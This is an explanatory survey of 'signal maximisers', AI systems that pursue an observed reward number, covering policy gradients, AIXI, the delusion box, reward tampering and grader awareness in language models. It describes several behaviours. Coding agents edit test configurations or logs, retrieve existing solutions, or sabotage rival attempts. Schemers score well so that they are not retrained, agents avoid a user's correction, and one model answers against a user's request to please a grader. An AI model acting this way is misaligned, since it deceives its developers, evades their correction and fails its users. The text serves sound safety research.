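# Signal maximisers: AI systems trained to maximise an observable reward number, and what that assumption requires

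## Training by reward and what a signal maximiser is

A signal maximiser is an AI system whose final goal is a high value of some number it can observe, such as its score in training, whatever the designers meant that number to measure. Researchers more often write "reward-seeker", "reward optimiser" or "reward maximiser" for much the same idea. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program acts, a scoring process scores what it did, and an algorithm alters the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Developers of language models rely heavily on these methods. Many arguments about the dangers of AI, and some proposals for safe AI, assume that a system trained this way will become a signal maximiser. Researchers disagree about whether it will, partly because the word "reward" makes several different facts about a trained system sound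 like one.

### A coding agent and its score

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands inside a software project. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, analyse a simplified one in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). Suppose each task gives the agent a project with a bug, and the agent works on it and then submits its changes. Its reward is the number of test cases the changed code passes, plus a score from a reward model, a second neural network that developers train on human judgements to rate answers. If the code passes seven of the project's eight tests and the reward model gives it 0.6, the reward is 7.6.

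The grader is whatever assigns the score. Here it has two parts, the test suite and the reward model, but a human rater or a monitoring program could assign the score instead. The policy is the rule that maps what the agent has seen so far to what it does next. For the coding agent, the policy is the language model. It produces a probability for each possible next action, so two attempts at the same bug will usually differ. Training depends on this variation because the algorithm compares attempts that went well with attempts that went badly.

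An episode is the stretch of actions that share one reward, in this case everything from opening the project to handing in the changes. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (Mallen, 2026) uses this definition and points out that an episode need not match a transcript. If developers also train the agent to review its work and confess to any cheating, and they score the confession separately, the confession is its own episode even though it is in the same transcript.

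Developers use rewards similar to this toy one. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the KwaiKAT team, describes a coding agent that earns its main score only if every test passes, both those that expose the bug and those that already passed. Smaller terms penalise garbled text and failed tool calls, give some credit for partial success, and add a judge model's assessment of how the agent worked. All these terms stand in for what a user wanted. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the team that trains the Qwen language models, calls tests, rubrics and reward models "proxies for intent, never the intent itself".

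### From a score to a changed network

The algorithm has to share out credit among the agent's actions. It does this with the return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow a given action, usually with later rewards counting for less. For the action at step t,

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, while if γ is 1, a reward at the end of a long task counts as much as an immediate one. Suppose the coding agent takes 40 actions and receives its reward of 7.6 with the last of them. If γ is 0.99, the first action has a return of about 5.1, because 39 steps of discounting remove about a third of the reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that developers who train language models on human feedback normally set γ to 1. All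 40 actions, including the useless ones, then have a return of 7.6.

The basic policy-gradient method turns the return into a change in the network. For each action aₜ that the agent took in situation sₜ, it adjusts the network's parameters θ as follows:

θ ← θ + α · Gₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

- π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took, in light of what it had seen.
- ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the gradient of the logarithm of that probability. It is the direction in which to nudge the parameters so that this action becomes more likely in this situation.
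- Gₜ, the return, sets how large the nudge is. A negative value reverses it, and the action becomes less likely.
- α is the learning rate, a small positive number that keeps each change modest.

The coding agent's rewards are all positive, so this raw version would raise the probability of everything it tried, by different amounts. Developers therefore subtract a baseline, often the average reward over several attempts at the same task. If four attempts at the bug receive rewards of 7.6, 5.2, 8.9 and 3.1, the average is 6.2, and the actions in those attempts get multipliers of 1.4, −1.0, 2.7 and −3.1. As Lambert explains, a baseline like this makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction.

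The formula doesn't refer to bugs, so an action that comes before a high score becomes more likely whether it helped to repair the code or to fool the grader. The Qwen team looked for shortcuts in the training runs of one of its models and found that the model had retrieved an existing solution in 4.32% of runs. Those runs passed the tests 72.34% of the time, against 59.99% for the model overall, so training on the test result alone would tend to reinforce the retrieval. Runs in which the model tampered with the tests did worse than average, at 47.29%. These are correlations across tasks of unequal difficulty, so the twelve-point gap is only a rough guide to how much retrieval raised the pass rate. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well in a way its designers did not intend.

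### Pushing towards reward, getting it and wanting it

People say that reinforcement learning "maximises reward". They may mean any of these:

- The training algorithm pushes the policy towards higher reward.
- The trained system in fact gets high reward.
- The trained system wants reward.

The algorithm pushes towards reward, as a short derivation shows. Let J be the average reward that the policy would earn over all tasks and all the attempts it might make. The gradient of J, the direction of steepest increase, equals the average over attempts of each attempt's reward times the gradient of its log-probability. The probability of an attempt is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and of the environment's responses to them. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on θ. Only the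 ∇ log π terms remain, so the update above is on average a small step towards higher expected reward. Practical versions add restraints, such as the penalty Lambert describes for drifting too far from the original model, though many recent training runs for reasoning models leave it out.

Whether a system gets high reward has to be tested, because it can fail to do so even when the learning algorithm does exactly what the mathematics requires. The KwaiKAT team had early runs that crashed or barely improved, and first blamed the algorithm. An audit then found faults in the sandbox, the isolated computer in which the agent works, in roughly 16% of attempts. One group of faults corrupted the test results for 6–7% of samples, in effect flipping their rewards, so the algorithm was partly optimising for false rewards. After the team cut the error rate below 2%, training collapsed about a tenth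 as often.

Wanting reward is different from being trained towards it or getting it. Lambert introduces reinforcement learning with a thermostat that earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of its target, and that learns by trial and error when to switch on the heater. Training pushes this thermostat towards reward, and it ends up getting plenty. Hardly anyone would say that it wants reward, or that saying so would help to predict what it does.

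It might help to describe a capable language model as wanting something, but high scores alone do not show what it wants. Imagine three coding agents. One wants the code to work, and another wants a high score. The third has a different, later goal and scores well so that its developers will keep and deploy it; researchers call such a system a schemer. On tasks where the tests are sound and the reward model recognises good work, all three may submit the same repair and get the same score. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* adds a fourth possibility, an agent with a patchwork of narrow motives and habits that together happen to cover every kind of task in training.

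The field's standard language makes this easy to miss. Lambert, for example, describes "the goal of an RL agent" as maximising expected discounted reward. Alex Turner, who wrote his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, says in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that he too once believed trained agents optimise reward. He now argues that they generally will not come to value it as their main goal.

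Ringer argues in *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) that a model in ordinary reinforcement learning does not receive its reward. The model acts, the episode ends, and a separate process uses the reward to alter the parameters. Everyday comparisons, such as a dog that learns to sit because it likes biscuits, mislead in the same way because they suggest that the model is given something. Ringer instead compares training to a breeder who tells a hundred dogs to sit and breeds only from the ones that do. The KwaiKAT agent fits this description well. During training, the network that acts sees only the history of its own session. A second network, the critic, estimates returns and may see the final pass or fail, but the team discards the critic before deployment.

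Ringer is right that reward selects parameters, and that we need a separate argument to show that the selected parameters give the system a desire for reward. Ringer also concludes that a model's learned goal will obviously be something other than reward, because the model never sees any. This doesn't follow. A student can work for an exam mark that nobody has shown her yet, and a language model trained on text about how companies train language models could infer roughly what its grader rewards.

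### The choice that marks out a signal maximiser

A system is a signal maximiser only if maximising the reward number is its terminal goal, meaning one it pursues for its own sake. A schemer also pursues a high score, but only instrumentally, as a means to something else.

Turner defines a "reward optimizer" by its behaviour alone. The agent must get a lot of reward and reliably choose reward without task completion over task completion without reward. In his example, the agent would rather take the reward without eating the pizza than eat the pizza and get no reward. Suppose the program that runs the coding agent's tests has a fault. If the agent repairs the bug properly, the program will crash and record zero. If it leaves the bug alone and edits one configuration file, the program will record eight passes out of eight, and the reward model will not detect the edit. An agent that understands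 the situation and edits the file, and that keeps choosing reward over task completion across very different tasks, meets Turner's definition.

The agent's choice is informative only if it understands its options. If it repairs the bug because it never noticed the fault it could have exploited, its choice doesn't show what it would prefer. The behaviour must also be reliable across tasks, because a single hack can come from habit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult tests as ones to skip without ever reasoning about how it is scored. The paper also describes the converse, in which a model that cares a great deal about its grader behaves well and never hacks anything.

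An agent can meet Turner's definition without explicitly representing reward or internally searching for ways to obtain it. Many learned rules of thumb, such as checking which file the scoring program reads, could be enough if together they steered the agent towards the score wherever it was tested. Mallen and Shlegeris similarly describe a reward-seeking motive as one that favours whatever actions are expected to lead to high reward. They mean this as a description of the system's inputs and outputs, and do not claim that any part of the network is structured like a motive. Experimenters can therefore look for signal maximisers without first working out how the network computes its choices. However, even good evidence about the situations they tested may be little help in predicting behaviour in others.

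A single choice of Turner's kind also doesn't show why the agent made it. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, describe a model that a user asked for a random odd number. Stray metadata in the prompt showed a "grader" that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4. It chose the rewarded answer over the one the user requested, but it might have valued the grader's approval in itself or might have been protecting some other aim. The researchers' definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers both. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs a choice in which a high score now damages whatever the system might want later. For example, a schemer, which is protecting another aim, has reason to decline top marks for something that will certainly lead its developers to retrain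 it, while a signal maximiser that cares only about the current episode does not.

The assumption that training yields a signal maximiser therefore has four parts. The system must be able to observe, or at least infer, a number. It must care about that number, and not just about the working code that usually raises it. Its goal must have a time span, which could cover only this episode's score or every score it will ever receive. The goal must also persist in situations unlike those of training, including ones with no apparent grader. Mallen, writing for Redwood Research, finds it unclear what a system that wanted only reward on the current episode would do if its picture of the world contained no such reward, though he thinks it might well act as if it were still in training.

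## Goals about an observed number and goals about the world

Theorists who study idealised agents can state exactly how a coding agent that wants a high score differs from one that wants working code. They leave out neural networks and training, assume an agent that already has a goal and unlimited computing power, and work out what it would do. Whether trained networks come to resemble such agents is a separate question.

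### Three value functions

An idealised agent acts, receives a percept (everything that reaches its inputs at that step), and acts again. A history h is the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, define the value of a policy π as the utility that the agent expects from following it:

V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π) · u(h)

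P(h | π) is the probability that the agent assigns to history h if it follows policy π, and u(h) is the utility of that history. The agent follows the policy with the highest value. Different kinds of agent differ mostly in what u measures.

The best-known example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal reinforcement learner. Each of its percepts contains an observation and a reward, and its utility is the discounted sum of those rewards. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) gives the rule action by action. As a value function for whole policies, it comes to

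V(π) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) Σₕ ν(h | π) · (r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …)

Here ν (nu) is a possible environment, ν(h | π) is the probability of history h in that environment, and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν. AIXI considers every computable environment and gives the simpler ones more weight. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all these environments, although another agent may beat AIXI in a particular one. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because K is uncomputable.

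Every r in the formula is a number inside a percept. The formula has no term for the repaired code, the chess board or whatever else the designers meant the reward to track.

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, describes an agent that does without an incoming reward. Its designers write a utility function U into it, and the agent applies U to its own history of actions and observations:

V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π) · U(h)

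Dewey calls this an observation-utility maximiser. U can be any function of the history, and AIXI is the special case in which U is the sum of the rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proves that an optimal policy exists for a generalised AIXI with any continuous utility function.

Dewey's agent doesn't receive its score, so it gains nothing by overwriting a stored reward unless U depends on that stored number. It can still gain by faking the observations that U depends on. A U that also depends on the agent's actions can prevent this in principle. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, show that if some fixed policy reliably completes a task, then there is a utility function that assigns utility only while the agent follows that policy. In one of their small grids, such a function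 would assign utility for moving one step up, one step right and then standing still. They concede that a designer who could write this function could usually program the policy directly.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, makes the larger change. His agent first learns a model of its environment, and then computes utility from the states of that model:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

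The model q is the most probable explanation of the history so far. Each z is a possible sequence of the model's hidden states, and u_q gives the utility of that sequence. Percepts now matter only as evidence about z. Hibbard uses his dogs as an example. He cannot see them, but he believes that they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about their happiness. He judges how they are doing from his beliefs about the world, and watching a film does not change those beliefs because he knows that films are make-believe.

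In the earlier coding example, the test program crashes and records zero after a proper repair, but records eight passes after an edit to a configuration file. An agent that sums rewards compares 0 with 8 and edits the file. So does an observation-utility maximiser whose U counts the passes in the test log. A model-based agent could instead assign a utility of 1 to working code and 0 to broken code. If, under its model, the code has a 0.95 probability of working after the repair and 0.02 after the edit, the agent repairs the bug, even though it expects to see a zero.

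If the test log always matched the state of the code, all three agents would make the same choice. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, which classifies agents by what they assign utility to, notes that many toy agents fit more than one description for this reason. Theorists can tell the goals apart only in a setting where the observation may not match the world.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau placed an imaginary device, the delusion box, between the world and the agent's inputs. With each action, the agent also sends the box a small program, which the box runs on the incoming percept before the agent sees it. At the start, the program changes nothing. The box stands for any shortcut that gives an agent control over its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

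Ring and Orseau considered four agents, identical except for their utility functions and how they weight the future.

| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it use the box? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in each percept | Yes | It can set the reward to its maximum at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show the goal reached, the sooner the better | Yes | It can fake those observations sooner than it can reach the goal |
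| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of its next input | Yes | It can feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out possible environments | Not consistently | A sequence it wrote itself teaches it little about the world |

For the reinforcement-learning agent the argument is a short calculation. Let P be the probability it gives to the box being real, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using the box. Rewards run from 0 to 1. If it tries to use the box, it can expect at least P × 1 per step. If it does not, it can expect at most r̄ in worlds with a box and, on the most generous assumption, 1 in worlds without one. It therefore uses the box by the time that

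P > P · r̄ + (1 − P), which rearranges to P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that can earn a reward of 0.5 per step without the box will use the box once it is about 67% sure that the box exists. If it can earn 0.9 per step, it needs to be about 91% sure. A higher reward without the box only delays the switch, because Ring and Orseau assume that the agent can explore until it is as confident as it needs to be.

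The goal-seeking agent is much less patient, because its utility halves with each step of delay. If the real route to the goal takes ten steps and the fake takes three, it will try the box whenever the probability that the box works is above 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1%. Using the box usually means losing its accurate view of the world. The reinforcement-learning agent needs to replace only the reward and can let the rest of the percept through, so it can still see the world accurately and plan in it.

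These results are less solid than theorems. Ring and Orseau call them "statements" supported by "arguments", and the statement about the knowledge-seeking agent concerns a version that already knows its environment. The agents in this first part of the paper also cannot be harmed, so using the box carries no risk for them.

Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, made a version that runs in a web browser. A small-scale approximation of AIXI explores a maze for a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile alters the agent's sensors so that every later percept contains a reward of about 10¹⁶, the largest whole number that the programming language safely handles. The agent plans six steps ahead. It searches for the dispenser until the sensor-altering tile is within six steps, then heads straight for that tile. Afterwards it does nothing useful, since every action brings the same enormous reward. The agent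 headed for the tile before it had ever stood on it, so the model it planned with must already have included the tile's effect. The demonstration therefore shows what a reward-summing agent does with a shortcut it understands, but not how it would discover one.

Hibbard designed an example to show that a model-based agent would not use the box. The agent's environment has three on-off variables that run through a fixed cycle, except that at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them takes the wrong value. The agent can read two of the variables and gets utility for correctly guessing the third. It can also overwrite both readings with anything it likes. Faking the readings gains it no utility, because its utility depends on how well its model tracks the variable it cannot see. With true readings it can work out that variable exactly, but while it fakes them, random errors go unnoticed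 and build up. Under Hibbard's rules, after 70 steps of faked readings its best guess would be right only about 72% of the time.

Hibbard says this is an example, and that he has not proved the result for a broad class of agents. He also says the protection would disappear if the environment had no randomness and the agent had learned it perfectly, because the agent would then lose nothing by blinding itself.

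### Rocks, diamonds and the current reward function

The delusion box falsifies what the agent observes. An agent might instead change the rule that turns its observations into reward. Everitt and colleagues study this in a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step its reward is

R = θ_d × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_r × (rocks in the goal area)

The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so the intended reward has θ_d = +1 and θ_r = −1. The observed reward uses the values the system currently stores, which start with their signs reversed. One tile holds a user, who corrects both values when the agent walks over that tile. Two other tiles hold the parameters, and the agent flips a parameter's sign by standing on its tile. With one diamond and two rocks in the grid, three plans give the following rewards per step once the agent has finished its deliveries.

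| Plan | Final θ_d and θ_r | Observed reward | Intended reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visit the user, deliver the diamond | +1, −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoid the user, deliver both rocks | −1, +1 | 2 | −2 |
| Avoid the user, flip θ_d, deliver everything | +1, +1 | 3 | −1 |

An agent that maximises observed reward chooses the last plan. Over the next 100 steps, its observed reward totals 300, while the reward the designers intended totals −100.

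This is reward tampering, which means interfering with the process that produces or records the reward. Older papers often call it wireheading, after experiments in which rats neglected food to press a lever that stimulated their brains. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering from gaming a badly written reward function that is working as written. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) points out that designers can address the latter problem, ordinary reward hacking, by specifying the reward better, whereas addressing tampering requires systems that cannot gain control of their reward at all.

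Everitt and colleagues have a different remedy, which keeps the opportunity to tamper but removes the reason for it. They trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that rewrite their own code. The agent judges every plan by the reward function it has now, including the parts of the plan that would happen after the reward function had changed. If Sₜ is the state of the grid at step t, then the agent at step k maximises

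Σₜ R(Sₜ ; θₖ) in place of Σₜ R(Sₜ ; θₜ)

Suppose the user has corrected the agent, so that it now has θ_d = +1 and θ_r = −1. The agent considers flipping θ_r and delivering everything. That outcome would score 3 per step under the flipped parameters, but the agent evaluates it under its current ones, where it scores 1 − 2 = −1. Delivering only the diamond scores 1, so the agent has no reason to go near the tile.

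But a correction by the user also changes the reward function, so the same reasoning can make an agent resist it. The agent starts with the signs reversed, so it values two rocks at 2 and the diamond at −1. If it foresees that visiting the user will make it deliver diamonds, it will avoid the user. It then delivers the rocks and gets an intended reward of −2, which is lower than the tampering agent's.

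To avoid this, Everitt and colleagues describe a second version, which plans as though its current reward function will govern all its later actions. This agent has no reason to avoid the user or to seek correction. It sets out to collect rocks, crosses the user's tile on the way, and then delivers the diamond, but this depends on the user being on its route. Which version is better depends on whether the designers worry more about accidental changes to the reward function or about losing the ability to change it.

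Neither version is a signal maximiser. If a corrected agent knew that a fault would soon reverse both stored signs, it would still deliver the diamond, even though its observed reward would fall to −1.

The argument assumes that the reward function scores states of the world and that it affects the world only through what the agent does. If other people could read the function, for example, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent would cooperate. The second assumption is realistic for a number in a locked file, but much less so for a reward model that a company publishes or discusses.

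Scoring states of the world is difficult because a real reward function usually receives data from a sensor. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. Four pictures fill its view, and the reward function then counts diamonds that do not exist. Judging plans by the current reward function does not help, because it makes the same mistake as any later one. The agent's need for accurate vision may deter it somewhat, but not if the reward function has a separate camera.

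Everitt and colleagues apply Hibbard's idea to this problem and base the reward function on the agent's beliefs about the grid. An agent that put up the pictures itself can keep track of where the real diamonds are. The reward function must then interpret those beliefs correctly. Suppose one version of the agent's model records 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained version records the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first version would encourage the opposite behaviour in the second, even though the grid had not changed.

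### Reward as evidence

Another approach keeps the reward signal but changes its role. Besides the observation-utility maximiser, Dewey proposed an agent that is uncertain about its utility function and learns about it from experience. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, use reward as the evidence. Their agent assumes that some true utility function exists, and that the reward it observes in a state reveals that state's utility. The value of an action a is

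V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s)

The sum runs over states s, rewards r and candidate utility functions u. B(s | a) is the probability that the action leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will then observe reward r. C(u | s, r) is how strongly the agent will then believe that u is the true utility function.

On its own, this change makes no difference. Once the agent has seen reward r in state s, it assigns probability only to utility functions that give s a utility of r. The expected utility of s is therefore r, and the formula reduces to ordinary expected reward.

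Everitt and Hutter illustrate the problem with a chess agent that considers two utility functions. It assigns probability 2/3 to the true one, which values a lost game at −1, and 1/3 to the other, which values a lost game at +1. Both value a neutral position at 0. The agent can lose on purpose and fix its reward sensor at 1. It will then see a reward of 1 in a lost game, conclude that losing is good, and value the loss at 1. This is higher than the value of the neutral position, so it chooses to lose. *value learners and wireheading*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a similar concern about Dewey's learning agents, though whether they behave this way depends on how they update their beliefs.

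Everitt and Hutter's solution is to restrict what the agent may do. It may take an action only if, in every state that might follow, the rewards it expects to observe match the rewards that its current beliefs about utility imply. In symbols, B(r | s) must equal C(r | s). After the rigged loss, the agent is certain to observe a reward of 1, but its beliefs about utility make that reward only 1/3 likely. The rule forbids the action. For the actions that remain, the value becomes

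V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

A loss is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. The rule still lets the agent learn from what it sees. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look should not make you think there is milk inside, though seeing milk should. The rigged loss is like opening the door while holding a photograph of milk in front of your eyes.

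They also tested the rule in a toy world with five real situations and four sensor settings, one of which always reported the maximum reward of 3. The ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always chose that setting. The restricted agent did not, and under most of the parameters they tried, the rule allowed it to choose only the accurate setting.

The result covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and it is not a finished design. The rule allows some kinds of tampering, such as fixing the sensor at 0 in the chess example, and relies on the agent having no reason to use them. Designers must also supply initial beliefs about utility that agree with the agent's reward predictions whenever its sensor is accurate. Everitt and Hutter suggest ways to obtain these beliefs for small, finite sets of utility functions, but leave the general problem open.

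### What designers have to specify

Reward is attractive because it lets designers avoid all this. If they want diamonds, they can look at each object the agent brings them and press a reward button when it is a diamond. They don't have to find the part of the system's model that represents diamonds, or even know whether there is one.

An agent with a utility function over states, by contrast, evaluates that function on its own internal representation of the world, which in a neural network may be hard for people to interpret. Hibbard suggests that designers write specifications, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", for the agent to match against its model once it has learned one. This works only if the model contains something that matches John Smith and something that matches his health. Otherwise, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard thinks designers will know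 enough about the physical world to write specifications that work.

A short follow-up, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, adds that an agent with an inaccurate model will run into simpler problems long before wireheading becomes an issue. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. This is a fair reply about agents that misunderstand the world, but it does not help with an agent whose model is accurate and whose designers have tied its utility to the wrong part of that model.

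So a goal about the world is hard for designers to define, while a goal about an observed number takes almost no effort to define but causes problems later. In Everitt and Hutter's chess example, an agent gets a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. A moderately capable agent tries to win, because it knows no other way to get the 1. A sufficiently capable agent realises that it can get the 1 by altering its sensors instead. Both agents have the same goal, but designers can't tell from the weaker agent's good play what the stronger one will do.

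More reward data may not fix this, because a large reward could mean either that the designers like the diamond or that they like sending the reward. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* argues that, because of this ambiguity, capable agents would take over the reward channel.

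## Which number the system would pursue and whether it can observe it

AIXI receives its reward as a single number along with its other inputs, so it is clear which number the agent pursues and that it can observe it. When developers train a language model, "the reward" can mean any of several quantities, and the model usually observes none of them while it works. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, divides the process into parts. Something records the model's behaviour, an evaluator scores the record, a computer stores the score, and an algorithm uses it to change the network. Carlsmith groups these parts as "reward on the episode", because a model that does well on one of them in training will nearly always do well on the others. But he warns that models pursuing different parts might behave very differently outside training. For example, one might interfere with sensors while another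 alters a database.

### From the tests to the changed network

Take the coding agent whose code passed seven tests out of eight and earned 7.6, in a batch of four attempts that averaged 6.2.

| Quantity | In this attempt | What the agent can see of it while it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests the code really passes | 7 of 8 | The results of any tests it can run itself, but not of hidden ones |
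| The grader's score | 7.6 | Usually nothing, though it may find the grading script |
| The score in the log | 7.6 | At most, entries from earlier attempts |
| The number used in the weight update | 1.4, which is 7.6 minus the average | Nothing, because it also depends on the other attempts |
| The return credited to one action, minus the same average | 1.4 for each of the 40 actions, if γ is 1 | Nothing, because the reward comes later |
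| Influence on later behaviour | Nobody calculates it | Nothing directly |

For each neighbouring pair of quantities, an agent pursuing one would in some situations act differently from an agent pursuing the other.

The grader's score can exceed what the code deserves, as with the configuration file that makes the test program record eight passes when the bug hasn't been fixed. A grader may also reward something unrelated to the task. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a model found a grading script in its sandbox and added irrelevant text-parsing code because the script checked for it.

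*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses the log to show how training can come to favour a motive or stop favouring it. Suppose the agent wants a high number in the log. The training program writes each score there but calculates the weight update from its own copy, so the log itself has no effect on training. As long as the agent cannot edit the log, it can raise the logged number only by passing tests and scoring well with the reward model. This also raises the program's copy, so training favours the motive.

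Now suppose the agent can edit the log. It leaves the bug alone and types in a 9, while its real score is 3.1. The average is 6.2, so the real score gives a multiplier of −3.1 in the update, and training makes this behaviour less likely. The agent's motive is the same as before, and only the file permissions have changed. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes the more general point that the fitness of a motive like this depends on the system's abilities and opportunities. Training would do little to discourage an agent that repaired the bug first and then edited the log, because the edit would not lower its real score. If the agent first gets write access after training has ended, no update will follow.

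An agent that wants the number used in the update to be high would pursue that number even if the logged score stayed low. Redwood Research describes an agent that finds a bug in the training software and uses it to overwrite the number, even though its tests fail and the log still records a low score.

Such an agent could also gain by sabotaging the other attempts, because the update uses the score minus the average. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes GRPO, a common algorithm that works this way. If the agent could cut the best of the four scores from 8.9 to 2.9, the average would fall to 4.7 and its own multiplier would rise from 1.4 to 2.9. An agent that pursued only its raw score would gain nothing, because that score would still be 7.6.

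The return on an action usually gives the agent the same incentives as the final score. Even a penalty halfway through the episode doesn't create a conflict between them, since later actions cannot undo it. A conflict can arise if the trainer adds credit to one action but not to the others. In MONA, a training method, as Mallen describes it, the trainer adds an overseer's approval to the return of each action separately. Suppose the agent can write a tidy plan, which gets 2 points of approval and leads to a final score of 6, or a rough plan, which gets no approval and leads to a final score of 7.6. An agent that maximises the return on that action writes the tidy plan, for a total of 8, while one that maximises the final score writes the rough plan.

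A higher return does not always bring more influence either. PPO, another common algorithm, limits how far a single update can change the probability of an action, usually to about 20%. Suppose, for simplicity, that any multiplier above 2 has the same effect as 2. A safe repair gives a multiplier of 2 for certain, while a risky rewrite gives 6 or −1 with equal probability. The rewrite has the higher average, at 2.5, so an agent pursuing return should choose it. But the limit reduces that average to 0.5, so an agent pursuing influence should make the safe repair.

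An agent that pursues only one of these quantities could still understand it in several ways. Carlsmith distinguishes the reward a model will actually receive from the reward it would receive if its trainers selected the episode for scoring. If trainers score only one episode in ten, only an agent that wants actual reward has a reason to get its episode selected. He also distinguishes a goal tied to the reward process of a particular year from a goal tied to whatever process is in use. If developers replaced their reward model with a stricter one, an agent with the first goal would keep writing code that the old model would score highly, and further training would push against this. Carlsmith therefore thinks the second goal is more likely, although it gives the agent a reason to influence how the process changes.

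### What a model can know about its score

A language model normally learns nothing about its score during an episode, because a verifier scores the result only once the model has finished, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Whether the score is "observable" depends on which of these the word means:

- **Seen in the input.** The number appears in what the system reads, as it does for AIXI.
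- **Inferable.** The system can work out roughly what will score well.
- **Readable afterwards.** The number is in a file that the system, or another session of it, could open later.

Experimenters can put the reward number into a language model's input. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave models a numerical reward after each response, then prompted them again with all their earlier responses and rewards. The responses improved as this record grew, even though the models' weights stayed fixed. The researchers concluded that the models were optimising the reward.

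Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* by changing the rewards and keeping the responses the same. They reversed the rewards so that the worst attempts had the highest numbers, replaced them with random ones, or removed them. The model still improved almost as much as it did with the original rewards. The earlier attempts mattered more. When the model wasn't shown them, 16.3% of the programs it wrote happened to match a stored attempt, compared with 34.3% when it was shown the attempts without rewards.

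In another of their tests, with six models and a fixed record of five attempts, true rewards beat random rewards, reversed rewards and no record in only 14 of 360 model-task combinations. That count probably understates the rewards' effect, because the researchers counted ties as evidence that the reward didn't matter. The models were also small or mid-sized. Still, the experiments show that a model can see its reward and barely use it.

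Nor does a system need to see its score to pursue it. If it has some idea of what the grader might be, it can choose the action a with the highest expected score:

Σ_g P(g | h) · g(a)

Here g is a possible grader, P(g | h) is the probability that the system gives to that grader after seeing history h, and g(a) is the score that grader would give. Suppose the coding agent knows that one of the eight visible tests is faulty. An honest repair will score 7, whatever the grader. Code that simply returns the answers the visible tests expect will score 8 if the grader runs only those tests, but 2 if it runs hidden tests instead. If p is the probability that the grader runs only the visible tests, the agent does better to fake the answers when

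8p + 2(1 − p) > 7, which rearranges to p > 5/6

An agent will repair the code if it is 80% sure and fake the repair if it is 90% sure, without having seen a score in either case. A model may also be wrong about its grader, so it can pursue a score and fail to get it.

Some models reason about their graders. Højmark and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two of these versions wrote about what a grader wanted in 30–32% of transcripts. Models can also do this without writing it down. The researchers cite a finding by Anthropic about its model Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of the network's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

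If a system acts on beliefs about its grader, developers may be able to redirect it by changing those beliefs. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (Mallen, 2026) suggests describing the new reward in a section of the prompt that the model has learned to trust. This might work without further training, but developers would have to describe the reward honestly. Mallen expects that future systems will learn continually from their work and would discover any lies.

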